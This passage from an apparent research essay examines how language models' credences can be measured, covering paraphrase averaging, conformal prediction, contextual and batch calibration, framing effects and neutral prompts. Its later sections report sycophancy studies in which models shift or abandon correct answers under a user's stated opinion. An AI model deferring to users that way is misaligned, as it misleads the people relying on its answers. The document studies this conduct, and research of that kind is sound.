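If W is 0.5 and S is 1, six samples of one wording give 0.67, and one sample of each of six wordings gives 0.25. More samples of a single wording cannot bring the figure below 0.5. But the formula assumes that the wordings' errors are independent. If the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of 0.5, half of W remains however many paraphrases the researcher adds. That could easily happen when one program generates all the paraphrases from one original question. The formula also measures error from the average across all the wordings the program might produce, which need not be the model's credence.

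The gain was much smaller for the base version of Llama 2 than for the chat version. With twelve samples on TriviaQA, going from one paraphrase to six raised AUROC from 0.875 to 0.881 in the base model and from 0.792 to 0.836 in the chat model. On Natural Questions, the base model gained 0.001 and the chat model 0.050. Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model may have overfit to particular wordings when it was trained on human preferences.

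Cox and colleagues' measure of prompt sensitivity gives this explanation only modest support. With two paraphrases and six samples of each on TriviaQA, differences between paraphrases accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in the base model's answers and 38 per cent in the chat model's. They would expect about 17 per cent from a model that ignored wording. The base model therefore depended on wording nearly as much as the chat model did, yet it gained almost nothing from the extra paraphrases. Alternatively, preference training may make repeated answers to the same prompt too similar, so that any source of variety helps. Raising the temperature of GPT-3.5 also improved AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, reduced accuracy.

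### An assumption in place of a proof

Cox and colleagues justify the method with a claim about the model's "true response distribution" for the meaning of a question. If a question has m wordings, and Q(wording) stands for the model's distribution of answers to one of them, the claim is that

Q(meaning) = [Q(wording 1) + … + Q(wording m)] / m

They assume that every wording is equally likely and assert the equation on that basis. They then apply a theorem about long-run averages, by which anyone who keeps sampling the wordings in equal proportions will approach the average on the right-hand side. The theorem is sound, but it applies to any list of distributions, including the answers of a model with no view on the question, so it doesn't show that the average describes a state of the model.

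The equal weights also need justification. Suppose a claim gets 90 per cent under one wording and 30 per cent under another. The equally weighted average is 60 per cent, but if people use the first wording nine times out of ten, weighting by use gives 84 per cent. Nothing in the model determines which weighting is correct. In practice, the weights depend on how often the paraphrasing program produces each wording. The AUROC results do not test the equation, because the score they are based on measures disagreement and is not a probability.

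### A guarantee about answers

*Conformal prediction*, the framework that Xin and colleagues use, does have a proof, but it concerns correct answers. The method returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, it can score each option as 1 minus its probability. The researcher collects the scores of the correct options on many questions with known answers and sets the threshold so that about 90 per cent of those scores are at or below it. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85 and the options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the set contains the first two, which score 0.4 and 0.75.

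This works on average if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, whatever score is used. Even random scores would give 90 per cent coverage, though the sets would be nearly useless because they would include about 5.4 of every six options. Coverage is therefore no evidence that the score measures a credence.

Xin and colleagues average the scores over paraphrases before setting the threshold. In their hardest test, they set the threshold on original questions and apply it to reworded ones. To extend the guarantee to this case, they assume that paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. This condition would also help researchers decide which prompts to count, because they could start from any wording in the family and get the same average. But that average would still depend on the paraphrasing program, since a different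 program could define a different family.

Their results with Qwen3-8B, averaged over five benchmarks with a 90 per cent target, show the effect of averaging separately from that of a small network they trained on the model's internal activations. The last column gives the average number of options that enter or leave the set when someone rewords the question.

| Source of the probabilities | Wordings | Coverage (per cent) | Options in the set | Options that change |
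|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1 | 91.4 | 2.89 | 0.356 |
| The model itself | 6 | 86.1 | 2.04 | 0.579 |
| Network trained on original questions | 1 | 89.6 | 1.37 | 0.201 |
| Network trained with added paraphrases | 1 | 90.0 | 1.36 | 0.203 |
| Network trained with added paraphrases | 6 | 89.8 | 1.33 | 0.171 |

Averaging the model's own probabilities made the sets smaller but less stable, and coverage fell below the target. The shortfall suggests that the assumption about repeated paraphrasing does not hold exactly. Averaging helped a little once the network supplied the probabilities, but most of the reduction in set size came from the network, which learned from the correct answers. The network also raised accuracy on reworded questions from 66 to 80 per cent. Because it is right so much more often than the model's own output, its probabilities are unlikely to be a simple measure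 of the confidence behind that output.

### Subtracting the bias of a prompt

Averaging cannot remove a bias that the whole prompt family shares. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021), a study of GPT-3, proposes estimating each prompt's bias directly, a method called *contextual calibration*. The researcher first records the probability of each possible label after the real question, then replaces only the question with a *null input*, a string such as "N/A" that has no relevant content, and records the probabilities again. Dividing each label's first probability by its second, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the corrected values.

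Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.8 after the question and 0.7 after the null input. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for "True" and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for "False", and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.63 and 0.37. In log odds, the correction is a subtraction, 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, which is again a probability of 0.63. If the model had given "True" 0.5 after the null input, the correction would have left the probability at 0.8. If it had given 0.9, the corrected probability would have been 0.31, changing the model's verdict from true to false.

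GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive when the prompt contained one negative and one positive film review as examples. Correcting for such leanings raised the largest GPT-3 model's mean accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent, with four examples in the prompt. The standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Zhao and colleagues used the corrected scores only to choose answers, and they state that their aim differs from making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

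Many null inputs improve accuracy. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5 per cent without correction, 69.1 with "the" as the null input, 74.2 with "N/A" and 79.4 with "the man." The choice of null input matters more when the goal is a credence, because each one can give a different number for the same claim.

Later researchers found that null inputs can introduce their own bias. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM 2-S on whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Contextual calibration lowered its accuracy from 81.2 to 56.9 per cent. Their explanation is that when "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two match, so the model favours "yes". The correction then subtracts a bias that the real questions don't produce.

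In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) replaced "N/A" with random words from the dataset. On a set of tweets, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" after random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 after random words from the tweets. Suppose a tweet scores 0.9 for "hate". Correcting with the English words leaves it at 0.9, while correcting with the tweet words lowers it to 0.32. The second correction makes sense for this dataset, in which the two classes are nearly balanced. But words that are common in hateful tweets could also be evidence of hate, in which case the correction removes part of what the model has learned.

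*Batch calibration*, which Zhou and colleagues propose, needs no null input. It averages the model's scores over a batch of real questions and subtracts that average from each score. Across 13 tasks it raised PaLM 2-S's mean accuracy from 66.2 to 74.4 per cent, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4. But if the corrected scores were read as credences, a model's credence in a claim would depend on which other claims the researcher happened to test. For example, a claim at 88 per cent has log odds of 2. Its corrected confidence is 73 per cent in a batch with average log odds of 1, and 50 per cent in a batch with an average of 2. If most of the claims in the batch were true, the method would also remove confidence that the model was right to have.

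More recent versions refine the estimate of the bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) estimates it separately for each question, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for the number of tokens in each label before correcting. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) compares several corrections on five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, in cases of "label collapse", where a model gives nearly the same label whatever the question. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 such cases. Batch calibration restored a balance between the labels in all 45, as expected because it centres the scores, and restored accuracy in 36.

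Those 36 cases are good evidence for part of the single-credence picture. The model's scores did distinguish between the questions, but a large prompt bias had hidden this. In the other nine, the scores contained no information about the questions once the bias was gone. Even the successful corrections worked only because Guo and Yuan had balanced the two classes, so centring the scores put the boundary between the labels in roughly the right place.

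### What the replies cannot settle

These methods all face the same mathematical obstacle. Write a(q) for the model's credence in claim q and b(p) for the bias of prompt p, both in log odds, and ignore interaction and sampling error for now. Then

reply to claim q under prompt p = a(q) + b(p)

Adding any number c to every a(q) and subtracting it from every b(p) leaves their sum unchanged, because [a(q) + c] + [b(p) − c] = a(q) + b(p). The predicted replies stay the same, so the original and shifted credences fit the data equally well, however many claims, prompts and samples the researcher collects. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, and allowing for interaction or sampling error does not remove it.

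Suppose a model gives 73 per cent for a claim about rivers and 88 per cent for a claim about chemistry under prompt A, and 88 and 95 per cent under prompt B. In log odds, these replies are about 1 and 2 under A, and 2 and 3 under B. The model's credences could be 73 and 88 per cent, with A unbiased and B adding 1 to the log odds. They could also be 50 and 73 per cent, with A adding 1 and B adding 2. Both accounts reproduce all four replies. The replies show that the two claims are 1 apart in log odds and that B pushes confidence 1 higher than A, but they don't show whether the model's credence in the claim about rivers is above 50 per cent.

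The variance split in the previous section measured each prompt against the average prompt. This convention is harmless for comparing prompts, but reading the average over prompts as the model's credence requires the substantial assumption that the average prompt is unbiased. Each of the other methods sets the level of the credence with its own assumption, shown here for true-or-false claims.

| Method | Assumption that fixes the level |
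|---|---|
| Averaging log odds over prompts | The biases of the prompts average zero |
| Contextual calibration | The unbiased confidence for the null input is 50 per cent |
| Correction with random words from the dataset | The unbiased confidence for those words is 50 per cent |
| Batch calibration | The credences in the batch have average log odds of zero |
| Fitting confidence to correctness | The model's average credence equals its accuracy |

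The last assumption would rule out general overconfidence by definition. The others may be reasonable in particular cases, but they can contradict one another, and we can't use the replies to the claims to choose between them. Whether any prompt or null input should be the zero point is a separate question.

The negation test can settle the level by giving a value for b(p), but only if the prompt pushes the replies to a claim and its denial equally and the model has coherent credences. On the no-credence reading, the second condition fails. The test also does not settle the *scale*, since it cannot detect a prompt that pushes every reply towards the extremes.

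### Why better scores are weak evidence

A correction can make a model more accurate without getting closer to what the model believes, because accuracy on a two-way choice depends only on which side of the boundary each score falls. For one of GPT-3's film-review prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.68 would make the model right 94 per cent of the time. Any correction that puts the boundary there is equally accurate, whether it turns a raw score of 0.9 into 0.81 or 0.99.

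Calibration compares the measured credences with the facts, not with the model's beliefs, so an accurate measurement of an overconfident model should show overconfidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of 100 claims, of which 70 are true. A perfect measurement would return 0.95 every time, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. A method that returned 0.7 every time would have an ECE of zero but be wrong about all 100 credences.

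Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, improved calibration without trying to find a credence. They trained CalibFormer, a separate network with only 0.61 million parameters, to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Its inputs are the probabilities the model gives to labels and the model's record on the solved examples in the prompt. On eight tasks with randomly chosen prompt examples, CalibFormer reduced the ECE of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 0.257 to 0.072. On four of those tasks, it reduced that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.122 to 0.045.

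The methods that resemble a search for an underlying credence did much worse on Phi-4-mini. Averaging over five orderings of the examples lowered ECE only to 0.214, and subtracting an estimated prompt bias raised it to 0.278. For the reason just given, these results do not prove that the methods miss the model's credence. CalibFormer's success isn't evidence that the model has a credence either. If a friend who says "I'm 95 per cent sure" is right only 70 per cent of the time, a listener can learn to be 70 per cent confident in what the friend says. That 70 per cent is the listener's confidence, and it would be just as useful if the friend said "95 per cent" out of habit.

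Averaging can also improve predictions when the replies don't reflect a common belief. If ten people guess the length of a river, some too high and some too low, their average will usually be closer to the truth than most of the guesses, even if none of the ten would accept it as their own estimate. The gains that Cox and colleagues got from paraphrasing could have a similar source, since each wording may draw on somewhat different things the model has learned.

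## When does the wording of a prompt give a model reason to change its credence?

Averaging over prompts and subtracting a prompt's bias both treat any effect of wording as error. That makes sense for a stray comma, but people's choice of words can depend on what they know. Someone who asks "Isn't the Rio Grande longer than the Danube?" probably thinks it is. If people ask that way more often when the answer is yes, a model has some reason to report higher confidence than it would after a plain "Is the Rio Grande longer than the Danube?"

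### What a choice of words gives away

Psychologists faced the same problem in research on *framing*, where two descriptions of the same facts lead people to different decisions. They usually called such differences irrational because the descriptions were logically equivalent (neither could be true without the other). Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a stricter standard, under which two descriptions are *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

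Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that logically equivalent statements can give a listener different information. A listener who hears A learns that the speaker said A, which is not equivalent to the speaker's having said B, even if A and B are themselves equivalent. This answers an argument for the older standard, that hearing A rather than B should make no difference because whatever follows from one also follows from the other.

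In one of their experiments, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had one with five black sides and one white. When each colour came up three times, 83 per cent of the first group said black had come up three times out of six, but only 36 per cent of the second group did. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they would expect from their die.

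A listener who has not seen the die can use this. Suppose the listener knows that each colour came up three times and thinks the two kinds of die equally likely. The listener should then put the probability that black is the rarer colour on the die at 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or 70 per cent, after hearing about black, and at 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or 21 per cent, after hearing about white. McKenzie and Nelson had found a similar pattern in 2003 with cups of water and medical treatments, and their listeners did infer the missing information from the description, as the *information leakage* account of framing holds.

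### How far a wording should move a credence

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim, and people use a certain wording with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives a new credence of

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

If people use one other wording the rest of the time, its probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, and seeing that wording should lower the credence to 0.42/0.74 = 0.57. Replies of 69 and 57 per cent would then both be correct, and compatible with a single credence that changes with the evidence.

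The model should expect the first wording with probability 0.26 and the second with probability 0.74. Weighted in this way, the two new credences average back to the old one:

0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.568 = 0.60

The same constraint holds for any evidence, because someone who expected their credence to rise on average should already have raised it.

An unweighted average of the two replies is 0.63, which is close, but the error can be much larger when a wording is rare and strong evidence. Suppose people use a wording with probability 0.09 when the claim is true and 0.01 when it is false. Hearing it should raise a credence of 0.6 to 0.93, and hearing anything else should lower it to 0.58. The unweighted average of these is 0.76. Recovering 0.6 requires weighting them by the model's own probabilities of encountering each wording, 0.058 and 0.942. These weights apply to probabilities, and using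 them to average log odds gives 0.61. So if wording is evidence, there is a principled way to choose the weights. But the weighted average only recovers the credence from before the question arrived. After hearing the first of the original two wordings, the model should have a credence of 0.69.

The constraint can also expose shifts that evidence can't explain. Suppose a model gives a claim 60 per cent when the user offers no opinion, 75 per cent when the user thinks it true and 65 per cent when the user thinks it false. No weighted average of 75 and 65 equals 60, so unless the user's silence was informative, at least one of these shifts is a mistake.

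In the negation test described earlier, a model gave 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its denial. A bias towards agreement would explain those replies, but so could treating the wording of a question as evidence. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in the claim and assumes that any question is 1.5 times as likely to come up if the statement it contains is true. It should then give the claim 0.69 and the denial 0.50. The two explanations predict almost the same numbers and differ only in whether the shift is justified.

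A similar point applies to Kim and Kang's finding that models gave around 0.8 to each of two rival answers when the prompt presented each in turn as the model's own guess. If a model's guesses are usually right, the fact that it guessed an answer is evidence for that answer. The two figures rest on different evidence, so they can add up to more than 1 without contradiction.

### Telling evidence from mere influence

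One way to test whether the model is treating the wording as evidence is to tell it that a coin toss chose the wording. A wording chosen at random is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it is not evidence about the claim, and the replies of 69 and 57 per cent should both return to 60. If the gap remains, the wording is influencing the model without giving it a reason to change its credence.

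In this *random-wording test*, the prompt should show both wordings and say which one the coin picked, so that the model reads nearly the same text in both cases. In a comparison condition, the prompt could say that someone who had looked up the answer chose the wording, which should widen the gap. Researchers would also have to check that the model understands the statement about the coin. No one seems to have published results from this test on a language model.

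The closest result comes from a study of people. *Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018) put 146 students in pairs. In each round, one student chose between two descriptions, and the other guessed the reference point behind the choice, such as whether the typical level was high or low. For the first 16 rounds, both scored when the guess was right. For the next 16, the describer scored only when the guess was wrong. Describers then stopped choosing descriptions according to the reference point, and guessers stopped drawing different inferences from different descriptions. Practice or fatigue may have contributed, since the competitive rounds came second, but the result suggests that people can stop relying on wording when it is no longer informative.

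A related test is whether wording matters less to people who already have the information it might leak. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, asked people to rate a basketball player who had either "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. The estimated gap between the two versions was 2.27 points on a ten-point scale among people who got every question wrong in a basketball quiz. It was 0.56 among those with full marks, who presumably knew what a normal percentage was. Knowledge of basketball made almost no difference to a similar gap in ratings of a medical treatment.

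*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this test for models. Each model could open up to four of seven cards with further information, then chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the options described as gains or losses. The gap between the two framings shrank in most models, but it fell to within ten points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Ten combinations still showed an effect, and six were inconclusive. Gaps of 28 to 66 points remained in two models.

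Gaps that large are hard to explain as inferences about missing facts, though the cards may not have contained what the wording suggested. The study measured choices, which depend on preferences as well as credences, and Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether choices between a sure thing and a gamble involve much leakage. None of the six models tested was a reasoning model, and the study cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

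Researchers could also compare the size of a shift with the real association between wording and truth, by collecting questions that people have asked, recording the wording and checking the answers. If 30 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones came in a certain wording, the justified shift would be log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.4 in log odds. A shift of 2 would be five times too large. No one seems to have published this comparison for ordinary paraphrases. In most experiments on prompt sensitivity the association is zero, because a program writes the same set of paraphrases for every claim, true or false. A model trained on human conversation cannot detect this, so a shift that is misplaced in the experiment may still be reasonable in general.

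Some changes to a prompt, such as adding extra spaces or having a program shuffle the answer options, carry no information about the claim in any setting. Any shift they cause is error, as with the format biases described earlier. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) extends this to word choice by asking models to compare numbers. Using "more" or "less" in the question pushed models' answers in a particular direction, even though the numbers settled whether one quantity was more than, less than or equal to the other. *FramingQA* (2026) includes a similar condition in its definition of a framing effect, requiring both the evidence and the fact it determines to stay fixed. That condition is harder to meet when the evidence in the prompt leaves the answer open, because the phrasing of the question may be further evidence.

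### Confidence after good and bad evidence

Models should get credit for treating wording as evidence only if they respond sensibly to evidence that a prompt states openly. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this on 2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o by adding different kinds of passages to questions and recording verbalized confidence, among other measures. The table gives results for school science questions (200 for GPT-4o). The second column gives the revision that seems justified for a model already leaning towards the correct answer.

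| Passage added to the question | Justified revision | GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.851 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Supporting passage | Up | 0.943 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| About half of that passage | Up, by less | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.820 |
| Supporting passage plus sentences that contradict it | Up, by less | 0.945 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Correct answer reached by guesswork or vague memory | Up slightly | 0.835 | 0.902 | 0.880 |
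| Passage with its sentences replaced by false ones | Down | 0.827 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Passage from another question | None | 0.714 | 0.861 | 0.700 |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. Adding contradictory sentences made almost no difference, which seems too small a reaction unless the models already knew enough to tell which half was true. The guesswork passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points, so the model used the answers in them, but its reported confidence did not rise.

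The drop after an unrelated passage is the clearest departure from Bayes' rule. GPT-4o's average confidence fell from odds of about 12 to 1 to about 6 to 1, as if the passage were twice as likely to appear when the model's answer was wrong as when it was right. A small drop might be justified because people rarely offer a passage as evidence unless it is relevant, so a passage that doesn't mention the expected answer counts slightly against it. Confidence was closer to its level without any passage when the passage came from a completely different field. That fits this justification, but it also fits the simpler explanation, which Kim and colleagues favour, that text on a similar subject is more distracting.

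Each model reported confidence in whatever answer it gave after reading the passage, so these figures are not quite credences in a fixed claim. In one illustration, the model reads an unrelated passage about a flat tyre and answers "tire" with a confidence of 0.1. This shows low confidence in "tire" but leaves the model's credence in "mitochondria" unknown.

Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence, which always contained the correct answer. Verbalized confidence was higher when the passage described an authoritative source, included more detail, or reported newer findings or a controlled experiment. Sampled frequency also rose, but token confidence did not, so whether a model "responds to the strength of evidence" depends on the measure. With authoritative sources and more detail, verbalized confidence rose while accuracy fell. The higher confidence may still be reasonable,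 because an anonymous post generally deserves less trust than a textbook, and the models had no way of knowing that the two were equally correct in this dataset.

### The user's opinion

A user's stated opinion lies between wording and explicit evidence. Researchers call excessive deference to it *sycophancy*, but what counts as excessive depends on how much deference is justified. *SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy by nudging a model towards opposite views of the same text. It divides how often the model takes a view when nudged towards it by how often it does so when nudged away, and the score is the logarithm of that ratio. Rates of 80 and 8 per cent, for example, give a ratio of 10 and a base-10 score of 1. This isolates the effect of the nudge but does not show how much of that effect the model should have resisted, because the nudge may itself be informative.

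*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's opinion as evidence and uses a third person's opinion as a control. The models estimated, for example, how a negotiation would end or whether an action was morally acceptable. The prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of a named but otherwise unknown person, or the same opinion in the first person. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the third person's opinion added 0.08 to the log odds and attributing it to the user added another 0.07, together enough to move 50 per cent to 54. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40 in total, but 0.32 of this came from the third person's opinion. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, hardly reacted to the third person's opinion but shifted by 1.16 when the opinion was the user's, which would move 50 per cent to 76.

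The extra shift for the user is unjustified only if the user is no better informed than the stranger. That is plausible here because the prompts describe neither as an expert, but a user asking about their own negotiation would be better informed. In a small follow-up on Llama 3.2 3B, the total shift was 0.48 when the opinion began with "I think" and 1.11 when the speaker was "pretty sure". We would expect a bigger shift for a surer speaker if the model treats the opinion as evidence, but also if it simply follows emphatic language.

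Atwell and colleagues also compare each reply with the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the model's other estimates. They ask the model for its prior probability of an outcome and for the probability of the evidence with and without that outcome. This benchmark includes the evidence about the case but not the user's opinion, so using it implicitly assumes that the opinion justifies no revision. One could fill this gap by asking the model how likely users are to hold the opinion if it is true and if it is false. If the answers were 0.3 and 0.2, a shift of 0.41 would be justified. Claude Haiku's total of 0.15 would then be too small, and Llama 3.2 1B's would be nearly three times too large.

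Even when the prompt contained no opinion, the models' direct replies had a root mean square error of 20 to 45 percentage points against the benchmark. Estimates this inconsistent make it hard to say what a model's own credences would justify.

More recent models also revise their answers when someone contradicts them. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that each had answered correctly. They added a claim for a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed credible sources more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's. The user's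 claim had a similar effect whether the prompt said that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. This counts against the idea that the models were merely trying to please the user.

The experiments that state a source's track record come closest to showing how much revision would be justified. Suppose a model gives its own answer 90 per cent and a rival 5 per cent, and a source that has been right 80 per cent of the time backs the rival. If there are ten options and a mistaken source picks one of the nine wrong ones at random, the source is 0.8/(0.2/9) = 36 times more likely to back the rival if the rival is correct than if the model's answer is. The odds for the rival against the model's answer rise from 1 to 18 to 2 to 1, and the model should switch. But Shapira and colleagues chose the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. If a mistaken source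 would pick that option half the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 36 to 8, the odds are 4 to 9, and the model should keep its answer.

In a further comparison, half the suggestions were correct and addressed questions the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions from the user and 27 per cent of those from a source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the suggestions it had good reason to accept. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. Shapira and colleagues leave open how far a model should revise its answer in less clear-cut cases. Adoption rates cannot settle this without a measure of the model's confidence in its original answer.

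## Is there a neutral prompt that shows the model's own credence?

If a prompt pushed confidence neither up nor down, researchers could read the model's credence from the reply and use it as a baseline for every other wording. Averaging and bias correction lack such a baseline. Several default prompts seem like natural candidates, but it is unclear whether anything about the model singles one out, or only users' habits do.

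### The argument from training

Keeling and Street answer the worry about temperature by proposing to sample at the value used in training, and their answer suggests a way to choose a default prompt. That value, typically 1, isn't arbitrary, because training adjusted the weights so that the probabilities at that temperature predicted text well. Keeling and Street extend the argument to *top-p sampling*, in which software keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If a model gives 20 per cent to the report "60", 50 per cent to "70" and 30 per cent to "80", setting p to 0.4 leaves only "70", and the model looks perfectly consistent. Setting p to 1 discards nothing, so the reports follow the learned probabilities.

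Reading the probabilities at temperature 1 works well for a *base model*, one trained only to predict text, because those are the probabilities that training favoured. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. If a passage continues with "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" the rest of the time, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.76. However, these probabilities match how texts continue, which can differ from how likely a claim is to be true.

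The argument is weaker after *post-training*, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. These often include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Suppose "yes" is correct for 70 per cent of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and each correct answer earns one point. A model that says yes with probability q earns 0.3 + 0.4q points on average, so it earns most by always saying yes. Sampling at temperature 1 would then suggest certainty, although the accurate credence would be 0.7. Developers often penalise departures from the earlier model, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Sampling at temperature 1 still doesn't alter the model's probabilities, but they no longer have to match any frequency.

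The argument is even harder to extend to prompts, because training uses a different context for almost every prediction. Matching training therefore selects, at most, an average over all contexts, weighted by how often they occur in the training data, rather than a single prompt. The model's history does fix those weights, but the average is a poor candidate for a credence. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) point out in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and assert the opposite when it plays Aristotle. If it gave the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun a probability of 0.99 in 95 per cent of contexts and 0.05 in the 5 per cent set in antiquity, the average would be 0.94, but it would be odd to conclude that the model slightly doubts the claim.

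Weighting all possible contexts equally is worse than weighting them to match training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 strings of ten tokens, and nearly all are gibberish, so the average would mostly reflect the model's confidence after gibberish. Keeling and Street say that any method of pooling over wordings would need its own theoretical justification, and matching training doesn't provide one.

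### Bare questions and empty system prompts

The bare question adds very little, but getting a stated probability requires adding a request for one, and Xia and colleagues found that the wording of that request matters. Token confidence can be measured without such a request, but Kim and Kang's scores after a bare question still varied with the reply's first word.

Some equally plain requests produce much larger differences in stated confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. When the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, its estimates averaged 78 per cent. When it estimated, without answering them, how many it could get right, the average was 25 per cent. Accuracy was 36 per cent in both cases. On an easier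 set of questions, the two averages were 78 and 75 per cent.

Neither request contains a role, a hint or an opinion, so we can't choose between them by picking the plainer one. Answering a question can reveal how hard it is, which might justify some change in confidence. But if answering regularly makes a model 53 points more confident, it should have been more confident beforehand.

An empty *system prompt* is a somewhat better candidate for a neutral prompt. The system prompt is text placed before the conversation that often gives the model a role, so leaving it empty removes instructions that somebody else chose. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which describes a way to train models to express calibrated confidence, reports a similar precaution. Its prompts assign no role such as "expert" because roles had affected verbalized confidence.

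An empty system prompt is still a context. The model's input includes the markers that divide the conversation into turns, and some chat software fills an empty field with a default message about being a helpful assistant. Even if the field stays empty, the model could have learned to associate blank system prompts with a certain kind of conversation. For example, if they appeared in training mainly with short factual tests, the model might respond to a blank prompt as it does to a test.

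### Several ways to have no information

The search for a prompt without information resembles an old problem with the *principle of indifference*, the rule that someone with no relevant information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, that probability is 1/8. The principle gives two answers because it can be applied to either length or volume. Puzzles of this kind go back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

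Averaging over prompts with equal weights has the same defect. Suppose a model gives a claim 80 per cent under each of three exam-style wordings and 40 per cent under one conversational wording. The average is 70 per cent if each wording counts equally, but 60 per cent if each style does. Null inputs don't avoid the problem either, since there are many of them and they can lead to different corrections.

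This is a good argument against finding a neutral prompt by removing information, but it doesn't rule out finding one another way. If we learned that the factory's machine picks side lengths at random, we would have a reason to answer 1/2. A fact about how a language model works might similarly give us a reason to prefer one kind of prompt.

### Normal conditions

A defender of neutral prompts can agree that every input is a context and still hold that some contexts are normal. A red jacket looks almost black under an orange street lamp, but we don't conclude that it has no colour. On one common account, to be red is to be disposed to look red to ordinary observers in daylight. A model's credence could likewise be its disposition to report a certain confidence under normal conditions. We already treat people this way when we don't take an actor's lines on stage as evidence of what the actor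 believes.

Daylight varies between noon and dusk, so people who need to match colours precisely have to agree on a standard light. This convention does little harm because most things look much the same in any daylight. Comparing a neutral prompt to daylight therefore helps only if something other than our choice makes certain prompts normal and the model's confidence is roughly stable across them.

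The *chat template* with the trained assistant character comes closest to meeting the former condition. The template separates the user's messages from the model's replies, and post-training uses it to teach the model to reply as a helpful assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) collects evidence that models tend to return to this character. In a study it describes, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activations. The roles differed mainly along a line with teachers and librarians at the assistant end and ghosts and demons at the other. One of the models moved away from the assistant end during a conversation in which it was repeatedly asked about its own experience, and Beckmann and Butlin think such drift requires pressure from the conversation. Steering base models towards the assistant end also brought out helpful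 human characters, so post-training seems to have built on something already present in the base models.

This is a better reason for choosing a default than convenience, though the evidence comes from a few open models. But it only supports choosing a character, the assistant, and many prompts are compatible with that character. GPT-4o was presumably acting as the assistant both when its estimates averaged 78 per cent and when they averaged 25 per cent. Confidence varies so much across these prompts that the choice of prompt still matters.

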